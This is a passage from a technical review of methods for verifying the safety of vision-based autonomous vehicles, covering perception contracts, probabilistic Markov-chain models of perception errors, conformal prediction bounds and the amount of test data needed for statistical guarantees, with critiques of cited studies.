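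4. Otherwise it splits the starting states, removes some of the conditions, and starts again with a new contract.

In the first case study, a simulated aircraft with six state variables descends to a runway at a 3-degree angle. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns these into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation. Li and colleagues varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway from −6 to 34 degrees. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a correct contract for aircraft that start in a box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high.

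The conditions it kept have a complicated shape:

| Ambient light | Sun angle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Most angles | Mostly removed |
| 0.4–0.6 | 14–23° | Kept, because the sun makes up for the dim light |
| 0.95–1.1 | 14–23° | Removed, because glare hides the runway points |
| Above 1.15 | Most angles | Mostly removed |

Separate limits on light and sun angle wouldn't describe these conditions well, because a low sun makes the perception system fail in nearly normal light but helps it in dim light.

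The second case study is a drone with 12 state variables that flies through a series of gates. Its images come from a simulator based on a neural radiance field, a learned model of a real room. The drone starts in a box 2 cm wide in each direction. The algorithm needed 23 rounds to find a safe set of conditions around clear air and normal light.

Li and colleagues then simulated flights with the actual perception software:

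| | Landing aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, sun angle | Ambient light, fog |
| Conformance in the data used to build the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the conditions kept | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the conditions removed | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm clearly separates good conditions from bad ones, though it removed some in which a flight can succeed. When the aircraft could start anywhere in a larger box, 30 m long and 40 m high, the algorithm also found a set of starting states and conditions from which all 30 simulated landings failed.

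In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025), Li, Ji and colleagues extend perception contracts from safety to stability. Their contracts must also guarantee that a measure of distance from the intended path keeps decreasing. The researchers applied these contracts to landing, using both rendered images and images from Google Earth.

### What a conformance rate is worth

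The main objection to perception contracts is that engineers test conformance on data instead of proving it. The safety theorem requires every estimate to conform, but about 410 of the roughly 30,000 estimates from the 30 simulated landings fell outside the contract. That is an average of almost 14 per landing, so the theorem probably covers few of these landings, if any, although all of them were safe.

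Suppose a landing involves 1,000 estimates with independent errors. For 95 per cent of landings to have no violation, each estimate would have to satisfy the contract with a probability of about 99.995 per cent. Enlarging the allowed sets is often not an option, because the larger sets may include estimates for which the aircraft is no longer provably safe.

The simulated landings were probably safe because most violations were small or brief. In 29 of the 30 landings, the aircraft stayed inside the computed reachable set. These results are encouraging, but they come from testing and don't prove safety. A proof that tolerates violations would need bounds on their size and frequency.

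Hsieh and colleagues rightly warn that the percentage of estimates that conform isn't the probability that the car is safe. But they also conclude that the car is safe in the cells where more than 90 per cent of estimates conform, which is too strong because the remaining estimates may break the safety rule.

The rate also depends on how the test images were chosen. For the same landing contract, it was 92.4 per cent across randomly sampled states and 98.6 per cent along simulated flights. The drone's perception software also uses earlier images, so its error depends on the route as well as the current state. Li and colleagues therefore sampled images along the planned path, so the result may not hold on another path. They also calculated confidence in the rate with a formula meant for contracts fixed before sampling, even though they fit the contract to the same samples. A separate test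 set would avoid this problem.

A contract is still useful because it gives engineers a precise requirement that they can test on single images, without running the whole vehicle. Each violation also shows a state and condition in which perception needs to improve. But the proof establishes only that the vehicle is safe if the requirement holds.

### Deriving the requirement without the network

The requirement can also come from the safety property alone. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues remove the camera and network from the system and let the estimates take any value. An algorithm then finds the sequences of estimates that would lead to an unsafe state and forbids exactly those. The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that the system is safe with a given perception network if and only if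 that network satisfies it.

This approach has been applied to Boeing's TaxiNet. In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft's offset is left, middle or right, with boundaries 2.7 m either side of the centre line, and its heading is left, straight or right. This gives nine states, and the controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

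Suppose the aircraft is on the right and also points to the right. Only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

- offset right, heading right
- offset right, heading straight
- offset middle, heading right

The network may therefore get either the offset or the heading wrong in this state, but not both. Such requirements are less strict than full accuracy, and Boeing has used them to help specify what the network must do.

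The method scales well with the number of possible estimates. It took 82 seconds with 101 intervals for the offset instead of three. But it relies on a very simple model of the motion. In the nine-state version, an aircraft that goes straight while pointing right always moves one interval to the right, wherever it was within the old one. The result is therefore exact only for the model, not for a real aircraft.

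The weakest assumption also doesn't depend on how any network behaves, so it is useful before a network exists. The contracts of Hsieh, Astorga, Li and their colleagues instead describe the errors of a particular network.

### Why a contract can't check itself in flight

A vehicle can't use the contract as an alarm to stop or hand over control when an estimate falls outside M(s). Looking up M(s) requires the true state s, which the vehicle needs the perception network to estimate.

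Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this by deriving a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. This works in their model because the aircraft starts in a known state and each command has only one effect, so the past estimates determine the past commands, which determine where the aircraft is. On a real taxiway, wind or a slipping tyre would gradually make the calculated position wrong. The alarm would also go off on a long enough run, because the probability of a violation tended towards 1 for both versions of TaxiNet they analysed.

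A more general answer is to reverse the contract. The inverse contract takes an estimate and returns every true state for which the contract allows that estimate. In the lane example, the contract that keeps the car within 1 m allows an estimate of 3 m only at true offsets between 0.5 and 1 m. But it allows an estimate of 0 anywhere in the lane, so inverting that estimate gives no information about where in the lane the car is. A contract as wide as safety permits is easy to conform to, but its inverse is of little use at run time. A useful inverse requires a contract whose sets closely fit the network's actual errors.

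### A quadcopter that measures again

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such sets from data and tested them on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad, using a camera to estimate the pad's position. A small neural network took this estimate and the quadcopter's own state, and returned an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position or were large.

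The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fitted inside a box of 10×10×5 cm. Otherwise it flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten runs, while a version that always relied on its first measurement did so in only one.

This is strong evidence that knowing the uncertainty helps, but the perception problem was unusually easy. The pad had a printed marker, which standard software located without a neural network, and a motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's position. Most of the error came from a delay between the two systems.

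The experiment also shows how sensitive an inverse contract can be to distribution shift. Sun and colleagues report that the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19 per cent of measurements with the camera settings used in training. The rate rose in steps to 11.05 per cent as they increased the camera's delay. The 0.19 per cent figure is uncertain because they describe a test of about 300 measurements, in which a single miss would be 0.33 per cent.

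### Acting on the riskiest possible state

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses an inverse contract to change what the controller receives. In simulation, a car has to keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. For each estimate, a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, generates a set of possible true states. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were true. For example, if the car ahead could be anywhere from 15 to 25 m away, the controller assumes 15 m.

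The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three controllers, three roads and six kinds of weather. With the original estimates, the car was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these runs took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception.

In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set, and Miao and colleagues blame the failures on this. But the true state was outside the set in 8.8 per cent of the test data overall, and they don't report how often this happened in the successful runs. The controller clearly mattered too:

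| Controller | Scenarios made safe |
|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 of 15 |

The safety theorem behind the correction also assumes that any command that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for following distance, because braking hard enough for a car 15 m ahead is also enough for one 25 m ahead. The assumption can fail for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of the lane, the command that keeps it in the lane at one edge would drive it out at the other. The correction therefore works for lane keeping only when all the possible states require steering in the same direction, and heavy fog may make the set of possible states too wide for that.

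## What can be proved when perception errors are treated as probabilities?

A probabilistic model records how often the network makes each error, whereas a perception contract only separates allowed estimates from forbidden ones. Analysis with the probabilistic model produces a number, such as the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within 30 steps, and occasional bad estimates raise that number without invalidating the analysis. But the model must also describe how errors follow one another, which is harder to measure than how often they occur.

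### Turning test images into a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and Boeing's TaxiNet with a table of probabilities, in five steps:

1. They divided the aircraft's offset, from −8 to 8 m, into five intervals and its heading, from −35 to 35 degrees, into three.
2. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often each true interval led to each estimated one. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix.
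3. They divided each count by the total for its true interval to get a probability.
4. They joined these probabilities to a simple controller and a simple model of the motion. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each move depends only on the present state.
5. They used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the probability that the chain reaches an error state within a given number of steps.

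The counts for the heading give these probabilities:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, the network identified the correct interval for 62 per cent of positions and 70 per cent of headings. As with error bounds, the size of the network doesn't affect the analysis, and PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for the longest run.

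### The first step by hand

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heads straight. The network places it in the centre with probability 0.842, to the right with 0.148 and to the left with 0.010. The controller goes straight, which is the correct command, for three kinds of estimate:

- centre and straight: 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568
- right of the line but pointing left: 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.045
- left of the line but pointing right: 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.0002

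The correct command therefore has a probability of about 0.61. In the last two cases both estimates are wrong, but the errors cancel. The aircraft wrongly turns right with a probability of 0.27 and wrongly turns left with a probability of 0.12. Wrong turns to the right are more common because the network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one.

In the motion model, a wrong turn from the centre moves the aircraft one interval to the side and leaves it pointing outwards. The most likely way to leave the taxiway in three moves is to turn right (probability 0.266), fail to correct the heading (0.199), and fail again (0.172), which has a combined probability of 0.9 per cent. The equivalent sequence on the left has a probability below 0.01 per cent, so almost all the short-term risk comes from the network's bias in one direction.

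This calculation multiplies the probabilities of position and heading errors as if they were independent, although a dark image could easily spoil both estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed independence to keep the model small, and they point out that a confusion matrix for pairs of position and heading would be more precise.

### Rejecting suspicious images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also analysed a version with a run-time check. They used decision trees on a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of activity inside the network that accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system rejects it and takes another, stopping after ten rejections in a row.

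Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent passed the check. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting risks as curves. Solving their published model for its shortest and longest runs gives the values below:

| | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position interval | 62% | 66% |
| Correct heading interval | 70% | 76% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 moves | 21% | 14% |
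| Turns more than 35° within 29 moves | 25% | 13% |

These figures aren't realistic estimates of the risk for Boeing's aircraft. Like the simpler version in the previous section, the motion model moves the aircraft sideways in whole intervals, here of about 3 m, so it has fewer chances to correct itself than a real aircraft would. Comparing the two columns is more informative than reading either one alone.

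The model probably overstates how well the check works. It assumes that each new image has an independent 82.1 per cent chance of passing, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if glare causes the first rejection, the next nine images probably show the same glare. The model also assumes that the aircraft stands still while it waits for an acceptable image.

The probabilities in the table are estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used another tool, FACT, to compute confidence intervals for the final risks, at levels from 95 to 99 per cent. FACT first derives a formula for the risk in terms of all the unknown probabilities, and this formula grows quickly with the length of the run. Within a two-hour limit, they couldn't get beyond a setting of four steps, which allows three moves.

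Even that result required removing every transition that had never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced an estimate of right, so the interval analysis treats this error as impossible. A count of zero supports only an upper limit on the error rate, and that limit depends on the number of images. In the one case where the intervals with and without the removed transitions could be compared, they differed very little.

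### Why consecutive errors matter

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as the images the aircraft will encounter. The Markov chain also draws a new error at every step, regardless of the previous one, although real errors can persist from image to image.

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 1 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in three given frames in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a miss is followed by another with probability q, the probability becomes 0.01 × q²:

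| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Three misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1.01 frames | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.25% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 0.81% |
| 100% | no end | 1% |

All four detectors have the same error rate, so testing them on shuffled images can't distinguish them. Without an assumption about how misses are related, the best available upper limit is 1 per cent. To claim one in a million, engineers need evidence from sequences of images.

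The same effect could be large for TaxiNet. In the published model, the aircraft exceeds the 35-degree limit if it makes the same wrong turn twice in a row. For an aircraft starting on the centre line, the probability of this is about 1 per cent if the second estimate is a fresh draw, but would be 39 per cent if the second estimate always repeated the first. With real estimates, the probability would fall somewhere between the two, and the confusion matrix does not show where.

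In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested how much the length of such runs of missed detections matters. They connected the driving software Apollo to a simulator and removed the vehicle ahead from Apollo's list of detected objects for varying periods. A two-state Markov chain ("detected" and "missed") set the overall detection rate and the average length of each period.

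The car had to follow another vehicle to a red light. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect. If each gap was short, the car could often avoid a collision even with a low detection rate.

But short, frequent errors can still be dangerous. In another test, Apollo detected a crossing pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to recognise them as the same person. When this happened in close to half the frames, the software couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed and didn't brake. Which pattern of errors is dangerous therefore depends on what the software has to work out from successive images.

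Work on safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to justify a system's safety, also addresses the gap between errors in single frames and errors over sequences. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) treats independent errors as a special case and expects overestimates of distance at neighbouring moments to be positively correlated. *The missing link* (2021) requires a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence in terms of single-frame errors. In its example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming car lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. The linking expression can differ between conditions, since rain may affect many frames in a row, but someone still has to justify it. Mitra and colleagues list models that account for the order of observations as future work.

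### Separate tables for separate conditions

If engineers know that a lasting condition, such as darkness, causes errors, they can build a separate confusion matrix for it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this for TaxiNet, which estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones.

Suppose half of all taxi runs are bright and half are dark. A pooled matrix gives an error rate of 27 per cent and a 0.16 per cent probability of five wrong headings in a row. Separate matrices for bright and dark runs give an overall probability of 1.0 per cent, nearly all of it from the dark runs. On a dark run the probability is 2.1 per cent, 13 times the pooled figure.

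The method summarises each stretch of constant conditions by two quantities. A vector b gives the probability of an error from each starting state, and a matrix A gives the probability of ending the stretch in each of the other states. For a bright stretch followed by a dark one, the combined risk is:

b₁ + A₁b₂

The first term covers failures in the bright stretch, and the second covers aircraft that get through it but fail in the dark stretch. Further rules bound the risk when the order of the conditions isn't known in advance. This approach handles long runs efficiently and removes the correlation between errors that lighting causes. Within each condition, however, the model still treats errors as independent, so it doesn't account for a skid mark that misleads the network for ten seconds.

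### Intervals in place of single probabilities

FACT computes uncertainty from a formula for the whole run, so it handled only short runs. Another approach is to use an interval Markov decision process, which puts an interval around each probability and lets the model checker choose the least favourable values as it goes. The "decisions" are choices that the model leaves open, such as the vehicle's exact position within a cell, and the model checker also resolves these in the least favourable way.

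Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build these intervals for a detector in an emergency brake. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and allow for two kinds of uncertainty:

1. They compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. If the detector finds the obstacle in 90 of 100 images, for example, the 95 per cent interval runs from 82 to 95 per cent.
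2. They widen the interval, because detection may be easier at one end of the bin than at the other. They fit a smooth curve to the detection rate over all distances and add its change across the bin to both ends. A change of 6 points would widen the example to between 76 and 100 per cent.

Cleaveland and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability α among the bins, as with the region-by-region error bounds in an earlier section. The guarantee also requires the fitted curve to change at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. They found that this largely held in their case studies, but they didn't prove it.

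The method was tested in CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. The data for the intervals came from 181,000 images, taken during 500 drives towards a parked car at 6 m/s. In 500 runs of the emergency brake from 50 m at 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times, so the true probability of safety was about 34 per cent. Whatever the bin width, the range computed by the model with widened intervals included this value, while the range from a model with single probabilities did not.

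The result shows that ignoring uncertainty in the table can produce a wrong verdict. The confidence intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the 181,000 images as independent even though each drive supplied about 360 of them. All the drives also used the same model of parked car.

Probability intervals can in principle cover persistent errors. Because the model checker can use the worst value in the interval at every step, its result holds as long as the probability of each error, given everything that has happened so far, stays within the interval. If one miss makes another 90 per cent likely, the interval for misses has to extend to 90 per cent, so an interval fitted to an average miss rate of 1 per cent will be far too narrow.

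### Checking the model in a new environment

To deal with distribution shift, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check of whether the intervals still fit in a new environment. The method has three steps:

1. From data in the original environment E, it builds an interval model. The confidence that this model contains the real system is 1 − α.
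2. PRISM computes the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow, 1 − β.
3. From data in a new environment E′, it calculates the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals, 1 − γ.

The last step uses Bayesian inference to compute a confidence for each cell of the state space. It first treats every combination of error rates in the cell as equally likely, then updates these probabilities with the new observations. The method draws random samples from the updated distribution, and the confidence is the share of samples that fall inside all of the cell's intervals.

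Suppose an estimate in one cell can only be right or wrong, and the original interval for the error rate runs from 5 to 20 per cent. If 12 of 100 new images produce errors, the probability that the true rate lies in the interval is about 98 per cent. If 30 do, that probability is less than 1 per cent.

For the original environment, the guarantee is:

P_data [ P_run (success in E) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

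The inner probability refers to a random run of the vehicle. The outer one refers to the training data, which may by bad luck be unrepresentative. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, for instance, at least 95 per cent of possible training sets would lead to a correct claim that the vehicle succeeds in at least 90 per cent of runs. For the new environment, the guarantee becomes:

P_belief [ P_run (success in E′) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

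Here the outer probability is a degree of belief after seeing the new data, so it also depends on the initial belief. The guarantee weakens gradually as the new environment differs more from the old one, which is an advantage over a simple pass or fail.

The reported confidence levels don't fully support these formulas. The published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates in a cell but not among the cells, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues do divide it among their bins. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 cells, the intervals could be wrong in up to 50 cells on average, so confidence in the whole model may be much lower than 95 per cent.

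A similar problem affects γ. The theorem requires the new error rates to lie inside their intervals in all cells at once, but Peper and colleagues report the median confidence across cells. They chose the median because cells with little data make the minimum very low. But even if each of 1,000 cells had a confidence of 99 per cent, the probability that all the rates lie inside their intervals would be only about 0.004 per cent, assuming the beliefs about different cells are independent. The vehicle could still be safe if a few rates fell outside their intervals, but proving this would require a different argument.

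The median confidence works as a warning of large shifts. Peper and colleagues simulated a robot that moves to a target using a noisy estimate of the target's position. In four tests without a shift, the median confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten tests with the estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3 units, it was zero, and the robot's success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 3 and 51 per cent. They left out smaller shifts because they couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the model, so the tests don't show how large a shift must be to trigger the warning.

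### The mountain car

The study's only system with images is the simulated hill-climbing car from earlier sections. A network estimates the car's position from a picture with added noise, and the controller receives the true speed. Peper and colleagues divided the states into 1,008 cells and collected 100 images in each. The resulting model had about 23,000 transitions and took around five minutes to build.

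The paper reports two starting states from which the car reaches the goal, at position 0.45, within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991. One is at position 0.2 with the simulation's maximum speed of 0.07, and the other is at position 0.3 with a speed of 0.06. In both, the car starts close to the goal and is moving fast towards it. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, it arrives within four steps from either state even if the controller applies full reverse throttle throughout. The result shows that the method can produce a high bound, but the bound doesn't depend on the camera images.

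A harder test would start the car at rest in the valley, as the benchmark normally does. The car would then have to swing back and forth to gain speed, and a wrong position estimate could make it push in the wrong direction. Peper and colleagues give no bound for such a start. They acknowledge that nonlinear motion makes it hard to choose cells small enough for useful bounds without making the model too large.

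The mountain-car model was also checked against data from 50 further runs, but with the same level of image noise as in training. A smaller α gave wider intervals, which raised the confidence that the model fitted the new data but lowered the guaranteed probability of success. Using more images per cell would narrow the intervals at the same level of confidence.

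## How much data does a statistical guarantee on perception need?

The number of tests limits the failure rate that engineers can estimate from them. A guarantee needs the least data when every test succeeds, and a short calculation gives this minimum.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with such a record is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

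(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about ln 20, or 3.0, and the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand independent images without an error show that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent. A single error among them would raise the limit to about 0.47 per cent. If all 2,000 random starting states in an earlier section passed, the rule would raise the guaranteed probability of safety from 97 to 99.85 per cent.

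The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble later use, and that nobody changes the system afterwards.

### One failure in a billion hours

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion failure-free hours. Ten thousand vehicles running day and night would take 34 years.

The classic statement of this problem is Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper on ordinary flight software, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. It considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one unit, or 114 years when testing 10,000. If the software processes ten inputs a second, it may fail on no more than about three inputs in 10^15.

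A perception network doesn't have to be that accurate on every image, because a vehicle can usually recover from one bad estimate. But the same arithmetic applies to the events that do cause accidents, such as long runs of bad estimates. A simulator can supply more hours, but the resulting failure rate applies only to the simulator.

Butler and Finelli also examine whether engineers can fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The improvement from retraining a network after each failure is even harder to extrapolate, because the new weights may introduce new errors.

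Redundant sensors would reduce the testing needed if their failures were known to be independent. If a camera system and a lidar system each independently failed in one hour in 32,000, they would fail together in about one hour in a billion. Testing each would take only about 96,000 failure-free hours. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates. The same problem applies to sensors, since heavy fog could blind both the camera and the lidar.

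### The same calculation in miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating that death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

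The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the first of these distances. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. With three such crashes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.21. This difference is large enough to detect without billions of miles. For deaths alone, however, Waymo's mileage is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, which would be needed even if no deaths had occurred.

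The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently checked Waymo's crash rate, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes than for human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small.

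These figures are strong evidence about the whole vehicle in the places where it drives, but they don't give an error rate for its perception system. They also became available only after the cars had carried passengers for years, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what test drives could establish before release.

### Turning past errors into a bound

The rule of three starts with a definition of failure and limits its probability. Conformal prediction starts with a probability and finds an error bound to match. Engineers run the perception network on n images for which they know the true state, then rank the errors from smallest to largest. For an allowed failure probability α, they compute

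r = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and use the r-th smallest error as the bound. The theorem is:

P(new error ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − α

The theorem requires the n calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 values is equally likely. Independent errors from the same distribution are exchangeable. Under this condition, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than the bound is at least r/(n + 1). The theorem doesn't depend on the size of the network or the shape of the error distribution.

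With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.05, r is 95, so the bound is the fifth largest error. With 19 errors, it is the largest. With fewer than 19, r is greater than n and the bound is infinite.

Yang, Pappas and colleagues point out in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* that this probability also averages over the calibration data. A given calibration set may contain only small errors. With 19 errors, there is a 13.5 per cent chance that the bound covers less than 90 per cent of future errors. To be 95 per cent confident that the largest calibration error covers at least 95 per cent of future ones, engineers need 59 samples, because 0.95^59 is just below 0.05.

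### From one image to a whole run

The braking car in earlier sections takes up to 238 steps to stop. For the error bounds to hold at all 238 steps with 95 per cent probability, a simple method is to divide the allowed failure probability equally among the steps. This is a union bound: the probability that at least one bound fails is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities. Each step then has an α of 0.05/238, and a finite bound requires

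n ≥ 238/0.05 − 1 = 4,759

calibration samples for each step. They must come from 4,759 separate runs. Twenty drives would supply 4,760 frames, but the frames of one drive share the same light, road and obstacle. If dusk spoils one estimate, it may spoil most of the others on that drive.

Engineers can reduce the number of runs by recording only the largest error in each. That gives one value per run, so 19 runs are enough for a finite bound that covers a whole new run with 95 per cent probability. The drawback is that the same bound applies at every step, even where the network is much more accurate. The state-dependent bounds of Waite and colleagues are a compromise, with one maximum per run in each region of the state space:

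| Bounds that must hold together | Confidence required for each | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 238 steps | 99.98% | 4,759 |
| 7 regions | 99.29% | 139 |
| 1 whole run | 95% | 19 |

These are the minimum numbers of runs. With exactly this many, each bound equals the largest error observed, so one unusual run can make the bound too wide to be useful.

### What the bounds achieve in closed loops

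Waite and colleagues had far more than the minimum. They simulated 4,000 runs of the hill-climbing car, set half aside for testing, and used 500 of the rest to choose the regions and 1,500 to compute the bounds. The table gives the greatest width of the reachable set over 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long:

| Error bounds | Greatest width | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every state | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
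| Different at each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Different in 3 regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Different in 7 regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

Seven regions halved the width compared with bounds that vary over time, but took five times as long to verify.

The reachable sets in this table don't have the full 95 per cent guarantee. The calibration runs started anywhere between positions −0.55 and −0.45, while these sets start between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of that interval. In the worst case, all the failing runs would start in that fifth, and the guarantee there would fall to 75 per cent. Waite and colleagues also plot the sets for the full interval, and the 95 per cent guarantee does apply to those.

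In simulation, Yang and colleagues use conformal bounds to choose safe commands for a small racing car with lidar. They calibrate a separate error bound at each point on a grid of states, take the largest, and add a margin for the states in between. They use the result in a control barrier function like those described earlier. If each bound holds with probability 1 − α, the car stays safe over m control updates with probability at least (1 − α)^m. With α = 0.05, this guaranteed minimum falls to 60 per cent after ten updates and to 0.0005 per cent after 238.

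Their controller therefore updates as rarely as its safety margin allows. If the perception error is at most 0.2 m and the car moves at up to 2 m/s, a controller that allows for a total position uncertainty of 0.3 m must take a new estimate every 0.05 s. If it allows for 0.4 m, it can wait 0.1 s, but must keep further from the walls. A 75 per cent guarantee over ten seconds would then need at least 348 calibration samples at every grid point instead of 695. The formula also assumes that the sensor noise at each update is independent of the noise at other updates, which a smear on the lidar's window would violate.

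Conformal prediction can also restrict the controller's choices when perception is uncertain. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. For each image, conformal prediction produces a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A program called a shield then limits the aircraft's actions according to that set. The probability again applies to each image separately, so at 95 per cent per image, a union bound gives no guarantee for a run of 20 or more images.

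### What happens when conditions change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. In the earlier example, distance errors reach 2 m by day and 15 m at dusk. A bound calibrated only on daytime drives stays at about 2 m however many of those drives engineers add, and it may fail on every drive at dusk.

Including some dusk drives in the calibration data doesn't necessarily help. If they make up 2 per cent of the data, a 95 per cent bound can fail on all of them and still hold for 95 per cent of drives overall. If dusk drives make up 30 per cent of winter traffic, the bound may then fail on almost a third of winter drives, even though the calibration data included every condition.

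A new controller can also cause a shift, because it takes the vehicle to different states and so produces different images. Waite and colleagues require calibration runs with the same controller that they verify, and leave other cases to future work. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for robot navigation with a calibration method that remains valid when the robot visits different states. The guarantee still doesn't cover every kind of new environment.

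If engineers can put an upper limit on the size of the shift, they can allow for it in advance. If the probability of any event differs by at most δ between calibration and use, a bound that fails with probability α in calibration fails with probability at most α + δ in use. For a 95 per cent guarantee with δ = 0.03, engineers must therefore calibrate at 98 per cent, which takes at least 49 runs instead of 19. If δ is 0.05 or more, this method cannot give a finite bound at 95 per cent. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust methods of this kind for the gap between simulation and reality. However, δ is hard to justify, because nobody can measure the shift to a condition without data from it.

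### Monitoring and restricted operation

Some methods adjust the error bound during operation. A common rule widens the bound after each error that exceeds it and narrows it slightly after each error that doesn't. If the widening step is 19 times the narrowing step, errors exceed the bound about one time in 20 in the long run, even as conditions change. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds adaptive bounds into a safety filter for robots whose motion is disturbed in unknown ways.

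This approach suits motion better than perception. The vehicle can compare its predicted motion with its actual motion a moment later, but measuring its perception error would require the true state, as would checking a perception contract in flight. A guarantee on the long-run average also does not protect the vehicle at the first dusk image, when the bound is still too small.

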